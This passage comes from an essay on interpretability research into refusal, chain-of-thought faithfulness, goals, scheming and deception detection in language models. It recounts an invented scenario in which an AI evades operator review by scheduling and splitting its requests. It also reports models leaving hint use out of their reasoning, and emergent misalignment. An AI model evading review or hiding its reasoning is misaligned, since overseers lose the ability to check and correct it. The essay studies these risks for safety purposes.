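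Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this on three open models with seven or eight billion weights. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the fixed markers that follow it. At each position, they separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for requests the model handled wrongly.

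At the end of the request, harmless requests that the models wrongly refused were represented internally like other harmless requests. After the markers that follow the request, they were represented like refused requests. Harmful requests that the models wrongly accepted resembled other harmful requests at the first position and accepted requests at the second. The models therefore seem to represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the request and their decision a few tokens later.

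The difference between the averages at each place gave one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction led to refusals of up to 94% of these requests, and adding the refusal direction led to refusals of all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

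Adding either direction could make the model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two directions would have different effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

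Together, the two tasks are good evidence that one direction represents harm. A direction that merely promoted certain words would be unlikely to produce apologies in one task and "Certainly" in the other. The refusal direction behaves more like a decision variable, and perhaps a fairly superficial one that raises the scores of negative replies.

Harmfulness is thus a recorded reason for some refusals, but not all, since models sometimes mistakenly refuse requests that they represent as harmless. Something else must have led to those refusals. Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that superficial features of the wording can cause them, as when someone asks how to kill the lights in a room.

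A single direction each for harmfulness and refusal also turned out to be too simple. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction differed between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction varied less. Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku on 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that consistently influenced its refusals. The features fell loosely into several groups, so they thought the mechanism was more complicated than one linear yes-or-no classifier. They add that this fits recent work in which many refusal directions together form a cone.

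Their analysis also suggests that features for particular dangers feed into features for harmful requests in general, which then lead to refusal. Dictionaries trained only on activations from ordinary text contained very few refusal features. So the model may learn about many separate dangers from text and learn to treat them all as reasons to refuse only later, when developers train it as an assistant.

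### Declining for lack of knowledge

Claude 3.5 Haiku also declines some questions because it lacks the information to answer them. It answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise, it apologises and replies that it cannot find a record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model seems to decline by default, rather than because it detects that it lacks the answer. The features that make it decline appear to be active whenever it is answering a user, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

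Familiarity is therefore a recorded reason for answering. Declining may need no recorded reason, because the model declines by default unless something suppresses that default. The model does have features for unfamiliar names that also push it to decline, but activating them was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The researchers often had to use interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

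This arrangement would explain one of the model's errors. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. These features seem to represent familiarity with the person, whereas a good decision would depend on being able to name a paper he wrote.

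### Reasons in writing

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of working, before they answer. This text is an explicit record that anyone can read. It can also affect the answer, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input to its later forward passes.

A model's written reason is a cause of its answer only if the answer depends on it, and the text is a complete record only if nothing important influences the answer without appearing in it. Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers does not match how it adds them, which shows that an explanation given afterwards can be badly wrong. Reasoning written before the answer has a better chance of being accurate because it can influence the answer.

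Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often a model's chain of thought leaves out a known cause of its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

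In the remaining cases, the input affected the answer in a way that the text did not record. This does not make the influence tacit, because the activations might well contain an explicit representation of what the professor thinks, which the model used but did not write down.

The figures come from models released in early 2025, and they probably show written reasoning at its least informative, because a model doesn't need to write out any steps to copy an answer from a hint. When a problem is too hard to solve in one forward pass, the model has to keep intermediate results somewhere, most obviously in the text.

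### Policies a model can describe

A language model can sometimes describe a policy it learned only from examples. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two economic options. The training data never stated the policy behind the choices, but the models afterwards described themselves as inclined to take risks. Another model, trained to write code with security flaws, described its code as insecure.

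These models can also use the information for a different task, describing themselves. One might have expected them only to execute a rule, in Cummins's terms, like the chess network with a weight that favours early queen moves.

This is still not a recorded reason. The model may have a state for "prefers risk" that influences both its choices and its description. Equally, the same training may have strengthened many small tendencies to gamble and a separate tendency for the model to describe itself as bold. One could distinguish these possibilities by finding the state that produces the description, changing it, and checking whether the model starts to choose the safer option.

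### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran experiments of this kind on internal states that a model can put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the activations in the last layer, at the same token or a later one:

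$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}, \qquad t' \geq t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and the average covers many positions in a thousand texts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's final scoring step gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. Averaging over many texts picks out a general readiness to say the word, rather than how an activation is used in one particular sentence.

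The J-space is the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can account for. Typically about 25 directions are active at once, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

In one example, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that fit the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

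The direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly rather than the reason for it. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the numbers. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model worked out the animal first.

The researchers also tested whether the readable part of the representation determined the model's answer. For 90 two-step questions, they built a fuller representation of the intermediate answer by averaging activations over different prompts that implied it. They then split it into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 10% to 15% of its variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, but mostly through its effect on the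 J-space, since the rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space at its original values.

This is the kind of holding experiment the test requires, and it makes the intermediate answer one of the better-supported reason variables in any language model. However, it concerns the route from one representation of the spider to another, and doesn't measure how much of the prompt's effect on the answer bypasses those representations.

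Other decisions use information that the model can report, but they don't use the reportable form of that information. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and passages with lines of a regular length. For each task, they swapped the relevant words in the J-space, such as "Spanish" with "French", or line lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties.

| Task | Does the lens show the language or length? | Effect of the exchange |
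|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | None, the text stays Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | None, the model still notices the switch |
| Continue with lines of the same length | No | None, lines break in the same place |
| State the length of a line | Yes | "46" becomes "65" |
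| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | "F" becomes "S" |

The results were similar across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. For example, changing the model's representation of the passage's language does not change its decision to continue writing in Spanish, even though the lens can read that representation and the passage's language is the obvious reason for the decision. A researcher who only read the lens would have identified the wrong cause.

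When the model continues the passage, its choice of words must depend on information about the language somewhere in the model, and Gurnee and colleagues say that the same information is available in all these tasks. It would therefore also be wrong to conclude that the model continues the passage tacitly. They give the length of a line as an example of something models represent, and the model may represent it explicitly in a form that it can't immediately put into words. Their distinction between what a model can and can't readily say is therefore different from the distinction between explicit and tacit.

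Not everything in the J-space is a reason. In one experiment, the model read that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and then had to choose between A and B. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping them reversed the choice. "Switch" is best understood as a decision variable, since it represents what the model is about to do. The swap does not show whether the model also represents the bad result that led it to switch.

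Gurnee and colleagues tested how much depends on the J-space as a whole by removing its ten most active directions at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When the range was wide, performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage nearly as well as before. With these directions removed, the model did much better on a set of school mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers suggest that the written steps replaced some of what the model would otherwise have held in its activations. This supports the idea that the model relies on written working when a task requires it, even if a hint can influence an answer without appearing in that working.

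The lens has directions only for single-token words, so it may miss concepts that take several tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. One test checked whether a single exchange would carry over to many questions about the same thing, such as a country's capital, language and continent. The exchange produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its internal format for them may not match the directions for the words "two" and "three".

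## Goals and deception with no internal variable for them

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, which leaves its foster parents with only one chick to feed. The cuckoo does not do it for that reason, since it knows nothing yet about food or rivals. Dennett, who discussed the example in the 1980s, called reasons of this kind free-floating rationales. They explain why a behaviour exists, although neither the animal nor anyone else had to represent them. Cuckoos that happened to push eggs out left more descendants, so the behaviour spread.

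Training can do much the same to a neural network. It strengthens whatever led to good scores, and the network need not represent why those scores were good. If a language model is trained on ratings from people who slightly prefer answers that agree with them, it will probably come to agree with its users more often. Better ratings explain the change, but the model could agree with people without representing ratings at all.

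Deception can have a free-floating rationale too. A moth that looks like bark deceives birds without any beliefs about birds. Its disguise is inflexible, because the moth still looks like bark on a white wall. AI safety researchers worry more about strategic deception, in which a system misleads people when that serves its aims and behaves well when it expects them to notice. It is an open question whether a system must internally represent its aims, or the deception itself, to be that flexible.

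### Goals in a slot and goals in a tangle

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most organisms, such as plants, aren't optimisers either, because they only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. A Hopfield network would not count, since it lowers its energy without explicitly representing it.

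An observer can describe any system as if it had an objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call its behavioural objective. They note that even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. They distinguish this from the objective an optimiser uses in its search. Suppose an agent is trained in mazes where every door is red. It might be looking for doors or for red things, and its behaviour will not show which until it meets a blue door, or something red that isn't a door. If the agent is an optimiser in their sense, researchers could in principle settle the question earlier by finding the objective inside it.

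Even then, the objective might be hard to read. AlphaZero's network scores positions and its search program looks for high scores, so together they seem to fit the definition. But the activations hold only a score for each position, and millions of weights determine what raises or lowers it. If researchers found such a score in a language model, they would still have to vary the inputs to learn what it measured. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether a system needs search to pursue a coherent objective, so a dangerous system might not be an optimiser by their definition.

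Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In the clean case, a model has something like a slot for its goal, separate from its general ability to achieve goals. Changing what is in the slot would direct the same abilities at a new goal. In the messy case, people can still predict the model's behaviour by treating it as pursuing a goal, but the behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics and competing impulses. Carlsmith doubts that people have a slot. In his example, a man mostly wants to spend time with his family. It seems that a tiny change to the man's synapses couldn't make him devote himself to the far future instead, because too much else about him would have to change.

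If a model stores its goal in an internal variable, a researcher could hope to read the goal and perhaps replace it. Without such a variable, the researcher might find many states that each affect behaviour a little, but none that represents the overall goal.

A model with messy motivations might also acquire a clear goal later. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model collects gold coins because of various vague impulses until it reflects on them and decides that it really wants as many coins as possible for all time. Inspecting the model before then would not reveal this goal, because it did not exist yet. Carlsmith warns against relying too much on this story, since plenty of people do difficult work without ever organizing their goals, and those who do reflect often still choose short-term ones.

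Part of a goal can be tacit even if the rest is explicit. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with schemers, models that do well in training as part of a plan to gain power later for themselves or for other AIs. Schemers have goals that extend beyond the current episode, the period whose results training takes into account. A model whose goals concern only the episode need not represent when it ends. Its goal might be to give an honest answer, and nothing that happens afterwards might matter to its choices. The time limit on its goal would then consist of this indifference to later events, and no internal variable would represent it.

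### What "the model is deceiving" describes

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) applies Smith's argument about features to the hope of detecting deception from a model's internal states. Someone who calls a model strategically deceptive is describing it in terms of beliefs and aims. This implies, among other things, that the model would act differently if it had different beliefs about the people it was dealing with. A model trained always to say that the sky is green is not deceptive in this sense, because it would say so to anyone. Features and circuits describe the model's mechanism instead. There is no general account of how the two kinds of description are related, but the essay considers several possibilities.

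| What matches "the model is deceiving" | What a detector would have to read |
|---|---|
| One variable | That variable |
| A combination of simpler states | Each state, and how they combine |
| Several overlapping mechanisms | All of them, since the wording of a question may determine which one operates |
| Only the working of the whole model | Nothing smaller than the whole model |

Angelou and Smith illustrate the last row with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Certain patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. The rule does not mention gliders, and no single square contains one. If deception is like this, it is a mistake to look for the part of the network that contains it. Ryle's example of such a mistake is a visitor who sees Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

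The comparison is encouraging because gliders are easy to recognise and predict once someone knows their shape. A detector might similarly pick up a pattern across many activations, even if the model itself never uses that pattern as a signal.

One reader objected that "mistake" was too strong a word, because even if no simple description exists, it would help to know which half of the network was responsible. Smith replied that he and Angelou wanted to challenge the widespread assumption that every important state would turn out to have a convenient variable, and that they were not calling interpretability hopeless.

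They propose breaking strategic deception down into abilities that might have variables: modelling the world, oneself and the user, pursuing long-term goals, and reasoning out of sight. Models use these abilities in ordinary work, so researchers could train classifiers to recognise them without waiting for a model to scheme. But an honest model needs most of these abilities too. A good tutor works out what the student believes, keeps a distant goal in mind and leaves some thoughts unsaid. A deceptive model differs in how it combines the abilities, and there may be no variable for that combination.

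Lies may also be hard to detect. A lie is a mismatch between what a model says and what it holds to be true, and Smith doubts that a model stores everything it believes as a fact one could look up. It may have an entry for Paris being in France but none for a particular safeguard being adequate or a certain program having no security flaws. A lie detector could also miss a model that tells users what they want to hear, whether or not it is true.

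### Deception assembled from harmless steps

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has described how a system could deceive people although none of its individual habits is deceptive, a problem he calls deep deceptiveness. He makes the point with an invented story about an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory, where human operators review them. Training has given the AI an internal detector that shuts down deceptive thoughts, including thoughts about avoiding the review. The story goes roughly like this:

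1. The AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions and checks its plan for problems. It notices that long instructions have led to long delays. The delays come from the operators' review, but the AI can't follow up that thought.
2. It treats the delays like any other obstacle and looks for a pattern. Unfamiliar instructions take longer, and the delays also seem to have something to do with the operators. At this point its next thoughts set off the detector, and its reasoning stalls.
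3. A general routine for fixing stalled reasoning takes over. It tries a method that has worked on other problems, which is to translate the situation into an abstract graph of points and weighted links. Some of the points stand for operators, and the weights stand for how carefully they check.
4. A search through the graph finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so much smaller requests first.
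5. The AI follows this schedule, and its instructions escape a careful review.

Every step relies on a habit that is useful elsewhere. The detector does not react to the graph because nothing in training required it to, and making it react to such graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or plan routes through a network. Soares's main point is that deceiving the operators would help the AI whether or not it is inclined to deceive. An AI that is good at discovering and using facts about its situation will tend to come across this one in some form.

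The deception in the story still relies on internal variables. Step 3 creates explicit states for the operators and for how carefully each of them checks. These are reason variables, since changing the weights would change which day the search chooses. The plan is also explicit, and only the fact that it deceives someone is unrepresented. So the story shows how a detector for deceptive thoughts could fail, but a researcher who could interpret the graph could still see what was going on. Soares admits that the story is fanciful and expects the reasoning of real systems to be stranger and harder to follow.

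Some readers replied that an AI could have a real commitment to honesty instead of a list of forbidden thoughts. It would use its intelligence to avoid deceiving people, including by translating the solution back and checking whether it misled anyone. One of them compared such an AI to a company whose managers refuse to break certain rules. If someone suggested hiring contractors to carry out whatever steps a computer search came up with, the managers would see this as a way round the rules and insist on checking the steps.

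Others answered on Soares's behalf that giving an AI such a general commitment is as hard as giving it any other goal we choose, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The first group thought honesty might be one of the simpler goals to teach. The two groups also disagreed about how precisely an AI would have to learn honesty. Models have learned to write poetry without a definition of poetry, but misjudging what counts as a poem is harmless, whereas a capable AI could exploit a mistake about what counts as deception.

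No experiment has settled this. But if an AI did have a general commitment to honesty, finding it would probably be easier than ruling out every combination of individually harmless habits that might together produce deception.

### Looking for a goal in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid of walls and open squares towards a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on seven-by-seven grids and 78.7% of the time on fifteen-by-fifteen grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

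In one version of the task, the model had to pick up a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. This may be a small-scale example of messy goal-directedness, since the model usually acts as if its only goal were to reach the goal square, but something else also affects its choices. The experiment does not show whether any variable represents this tendency to move towards keys.

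Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a grid square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Each probe received the model's activations from just before it began to reason, along with the square's coordinates. On 11×11 grids, a nonlinear probe was right 75.7% of the time and a linear probe 39.1%. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

This does not follow, because the linear probe would have done badly in any case. For the square at $(x, y)$, it gives the label "goal" a score of

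$$u \cdot h + a\,x + b\,y + k,$$

where $h$ is the activations and training sets $u$, $a$, $b$ and $k$. The first term is the same for every square in a grid. So the scores always rank the squares in the same order, wherever the goal actually is. Even if the model stored the goal's row and column along two separate directions, this probe could not check whether a square matched them. A fairer test would train linear probes to predict the row and column themselves.

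The nonlinear probe's maps were blurred but informative. On average, its best guess for the goal's location was less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues take this to suggest that many mistakes come from a poor map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. Overall, though, the model's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because the probe reduces a blurred location to a single square. Alternatively, the model may use the grid in its prompt directly and make little use of the map that the probe found.

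Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations recorded before the model reasoned and 66.5% using those recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The earlier activations were better for predicting longer plans. Using them, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

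The evidence that the model uses what the probes found is much weaker. In preliminary patching experiments, the researchers used pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. Patching one layer at a time, at the kind of position where the probes had found the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they patched all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer.

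These probes tested for the location of the goal square, which is different from the aim of reaching it. The model presumably also represents the location of the useless key. Its aim could be a separate internal state, or it could consist in how the model uses the goal's location to choose moves. The prompt also states the aim in words that the model can use at every step, whereas it would not state a hidden goal.

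### Whether a goal depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their example is a mouse heading for some cheese. Its goal might be this cheese, any cheese, or the end of its hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. One can always add a condition to get a slightly different goal that fits the same behaviour. In some situations, behaviour reveals nothing about goals. If every path leads into a black hole, a mouse that moves at random reaches it as reliably as a mouse that is trying to.

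Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside will help. The mouse might recognise cheese only as something yellow, in which case part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside the mouse. They also cite a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in mice that tracked the animal's progress towards a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. That may be so, but a mouse could hardly track its progress without some information about where it was going.

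Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

A more modest explanation is that networks can do the same task with very different weights. Each network's weights must encode which task it learned, because it can do that task, and running it on examples of both tasks would probably reveal which one it was. These networks also wouldn't have goals by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since they only sort their inputs.

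The argument succeeds against the idea that each system has a single correct goal and a single correct degree of goal-directedness. But some descriptions can still be better than others, because they often lead to different predictions. Replacing the cheese with yellow plastic would test whether "cheese" or "something yellow" was the better description of the goal, and a blue door would provide a similar test for the agent in the maze. The causal role of an internal state also doesn't depend on what an observer thinks the system's goal is. When researchers changed a planned push in the Sokoban network, the box often went the other way.

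Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. This would work equally well for tacit and explicit goals. But a strategically deceptive system might behave well if it recognised that it was in a simulation. This possibility is one of the main reasons to look inside the system.

### A disposition that does have a variable

Some broad dispositions have surprisingly simple variables. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model to write code with security flaws made it behave badly in unrelated conversations too. For example, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. The training examples contained no such advice or statements, so the bad behaviour might have been a by-product of many small, scattered changes to the model.

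Later that year, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained an open model on bad medical advice and found that much of this behaviour depended on a single direction in its activations. They found the direction by comparing the model's activations when it behaved well and when it behaved badly. Removing it greatly reduced the bad behaviour, even in versions of the model trained on other harmful data. Adding it to the original model made that model misbehave. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. They described the feature that most strongly controlled the behaviour as a toxic persona.

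These results suggest that a disposition need not be tacit just because it is broad and unintended. But a variable that controls a disposition need not represent a goal. The toxic persona feature makes the model act like a certain type of character on many subjects, but it may represent only that type of character and not anything the model is trying to achieve. The researchers had also created the misbehaviour themselves with narrow training, and they could compare many examples of it with examples of good behaviour. They would have neither advantage when looking for a deceptive aim that developed during ordinary training.

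### Listing every feature

Enumerative safety is the plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. Researchers at Anthropic used the term in 2022, in their work on superposition. They hoped a complete list would allow claims about what a model never does, which testing cannot establish because nobody can try every input.

A list of a model's features can reveal a danger. If researchers find a feature for concealing information from users, and the model conceals more when they strengthen it and less when they weaken it, they have found a mechanism for deception. A feature's name alone is not enough to show danger, since a model also needs to represent harm to refuse harmful requests.

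Finding no dangerous feature in a model proves that the model is safe only if the list of its features is complete, the people checking the list recognise every dangerous feature, and every dangerous tendency has a feature. Better tools might eventually satisfy the first two conditions. But if goals or deception can be tacit, the third is false, and even a complete, correctly interpreted list would not be enough. Some searches for deception features have failed, and it is hard to tell which condition was not met.

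A search that finds nothing can still lower the estimated risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers think a model has a 20% chance of having a deceptive aim, and that 60% of such aims have a variable. If a perfect search finds no such variable, the chance that the model has a deceptive aim falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8} \approx 9\%.$$

If the search would find only half of the variables that exist, the chance falls to about 15%. A better search could lower it to 9% but no further, because the remaining risk comes from aims that have no variable. The result therefore depends heavily on the 60% figure, and nobody knows the true value. Work on emergent misalignment gives some reason to think it is well above zero, at least if deceptive aims resemble the dispositions that researchers have deliberately trained into models.

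## Telling a missing variable from one not yet found

When researchers search a network for the reason behind a decision and find no variable for it, the reason may be tacit. Three other explanations fit the same result, but each predicts a different outcome for further work.

| Explanation | What is inside the network | What further work should find |
|---|---|---|
| The reason is tacit | A mechanism whose effects fit the reason, but no state that stands for it | Weights that account for the behaviour, and no state that changes it as the reason would |
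| The variable is spread over many parts | A state made up of many activations that each carry a little | A small effect from changing one part, and the full effect from changing them all together |
| The method cannot read the variable | A state with an unexpected form, such as a circle | Another kind of probe that works on new inputs, and predictable effects from changing what it reads |
| The variable has no human name | A state with a definite role in the computation | A state that controls the behaviour, although nobody can say what it stands for |

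The variable is missing only in the first row. The first and second rows are easy to confuse because tacit behaviour can also come from many small contributions. They differ in whether those contributions add up to a state that later steps read. If a model spreads "this user is easily fooled" over a thousand activations and a later layer combines them, the model represents that content explicitly, just as it would with a single activation.

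The fourth explanation is a problem for the whole field. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) conjectures that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, and calls this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It argues that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true. The grandmasters who seemed to learn AlphaZero's unnamed concepts give the conjecture a little support. If it is false, researchers who count only the states they can label will mistake some explicit variables for tacit computation.

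### Reading what the network does not use

Probing can also lead to the opposite mistake, finding a variable that plays no part in the network's behaviour. A small example shows how to catch this. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The task presents two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or differ within both. A pair of circles and a pair of squares, for example, get a "yes". If each object is a 0 or a 1, there are 16 possible inputs.

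Suppose two networks always answer correctly. The two-stage network computes whether the first two objects match, does the same for the last two, and compares the results. The look-up network has 16 units, one for each possible input. The unit for the current input is active and adds either 1 or −1 to the score, and a positive score means "yes". This network never computes whether the first two objects match.

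A researcher who didn't know how the networks worked could run three tests on their hidden units, using linear probes.

| Test | Two-stage network | Look-up network |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe to predict whether the first two objects match | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Train the same kind of probe on random labels | Makes mistakes on over 99% of sets of labels | 100% correct on every set |
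| Copy the value along the first probe's direction from another input | The answer changes whenever it should | The answer never changes |

The first test can't tell the networks apart. The second is a control task, proposed by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019, which checks whether a probe can also learn random labels. If it can, its success with a real property may only show how flexible it is. The look-up network has a separate unit for every input, so a probe can give each input any label. The two-stage network's first layer responds identically to 0, 0 and 1, 1, so a probe can't give them different labels. With real models the difference is a matter of degree, and a probe that gets 95% on the property and 60% on random labels is better evidence than one that gets 97% and 94%.

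The third test is an intervention. In the look-up network, moving along the probe's direction raises the activations of eight units and lowers those of the other eight. Each group has four units that favour "yes" and four that favour "no", so the effects on the score cancel.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a thought experiment in *Parasite Features* to show that control tasks alone can't establish that a model uses a variable. They imagine adding one neuron to a copy of an ordinary English language model. The neuron is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine, and it has no outgoing weights. A probe could read gender from it perfectly and would do badly on random labels, so it would pass the control task. Changing the neuron would not change the model's output, which would show that the model doesn't use it.

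### Missing what is there

One direction may capture only part of a variable. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who showed that some features in language models cannot be reduced to single directions. The usual example is the days of the week, which a model can arrange in a circle so that Sunday comes next to Monday. The direction from the centre of the circle to Monday gives these values:

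| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

This direction is enough to identify Monday, but Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along it. They differ along a second direction at right angles to the first, where Tuesday is at 0.78 and Sunday at −0.78. Seven separate probes could also identify all seven days, but their labels would not show that the days lie on a circle, on which "two days later" is a rotation. Someone with only these labels might wrongly conclude that the model has no variable for a day's place in the week.

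Other variables may not be linear at all. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of the activations stores the symbol and their size stores its position. They knew of no non-linear variable in a pretrained large language model.

A representation can also look non-linear because researchers probed for a different variable from the one the network encodes linearly. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes were poor at predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, while non-linear probes did well. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked if they predicted whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to that player and which colour that player has,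 and no single direction can separate this combination.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to name a property in advance, but it can divide the activations into the wrong units. Take Smith's example of three colours and three shapes, and suppose the network has six perpendicular directions of length 1. It represents a red square as $r + s$, the direction for red plus the direction for square. A dictionary with these six entries reproduces every coloured shape exactly by using two entries at a strength of 1. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, reproduces them exactly with one entry each:

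$$r + s = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{r+s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Training a sparse autoencoder usually penalises the total strength of the active entries. That total is 2 for the six-entry dictionary and about 1.41 for the nine-entry dictionary, so training favours the nine-entry one. A researcher who then looked for "red" would find only "red square", "red circle" and "red triangle", and might conclude that the network had no variable for red.

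New combinations would reveal the problem. If the training data contained no blue triangles, the dictionary would have only eight of the nine entries. Adding those eight together couldn't reproduce a blue triangle exactly, because each includes the wrong colour or the wrong shape. The six-entry dictionary could still reproduce it by adding its entries for blue and triangle.

### A formal test

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a network implements an algorithm with particular variables. The algorithm and the network must give the same answers both in normal use and after corresponding changes to their internal states.

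The two-stage network can illustrate this, in a version adapted from an example by Geiger and colleagues. For inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$, its first layer has four units, whose activations add up in pairs to

$$a = \max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \qquad b = \max(0, x_3 - x_4) + \max(0, x_4 - x_3).$$

$a$ is 0 if the first two objects match and 1 if they differ, and $b$ is the same for the last two. The later layers compute $|a - b| - 0.99(a + b)$ and output "no" if the result is positive.

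When the network runs on 0, 0, 1, 1, both pairs match and the answer is "yes". Replacing the values of the two units behind $a$ with their values from 1, 0, 1, 1 makes $a$ equal to 1 and leaves $b$ at 0. The result is 0.01, so the answer changes to "no". The algorithm also gives "no" when "the first two match" is changed from true to false. If the network and the algorithm agree after every such swap, for both variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

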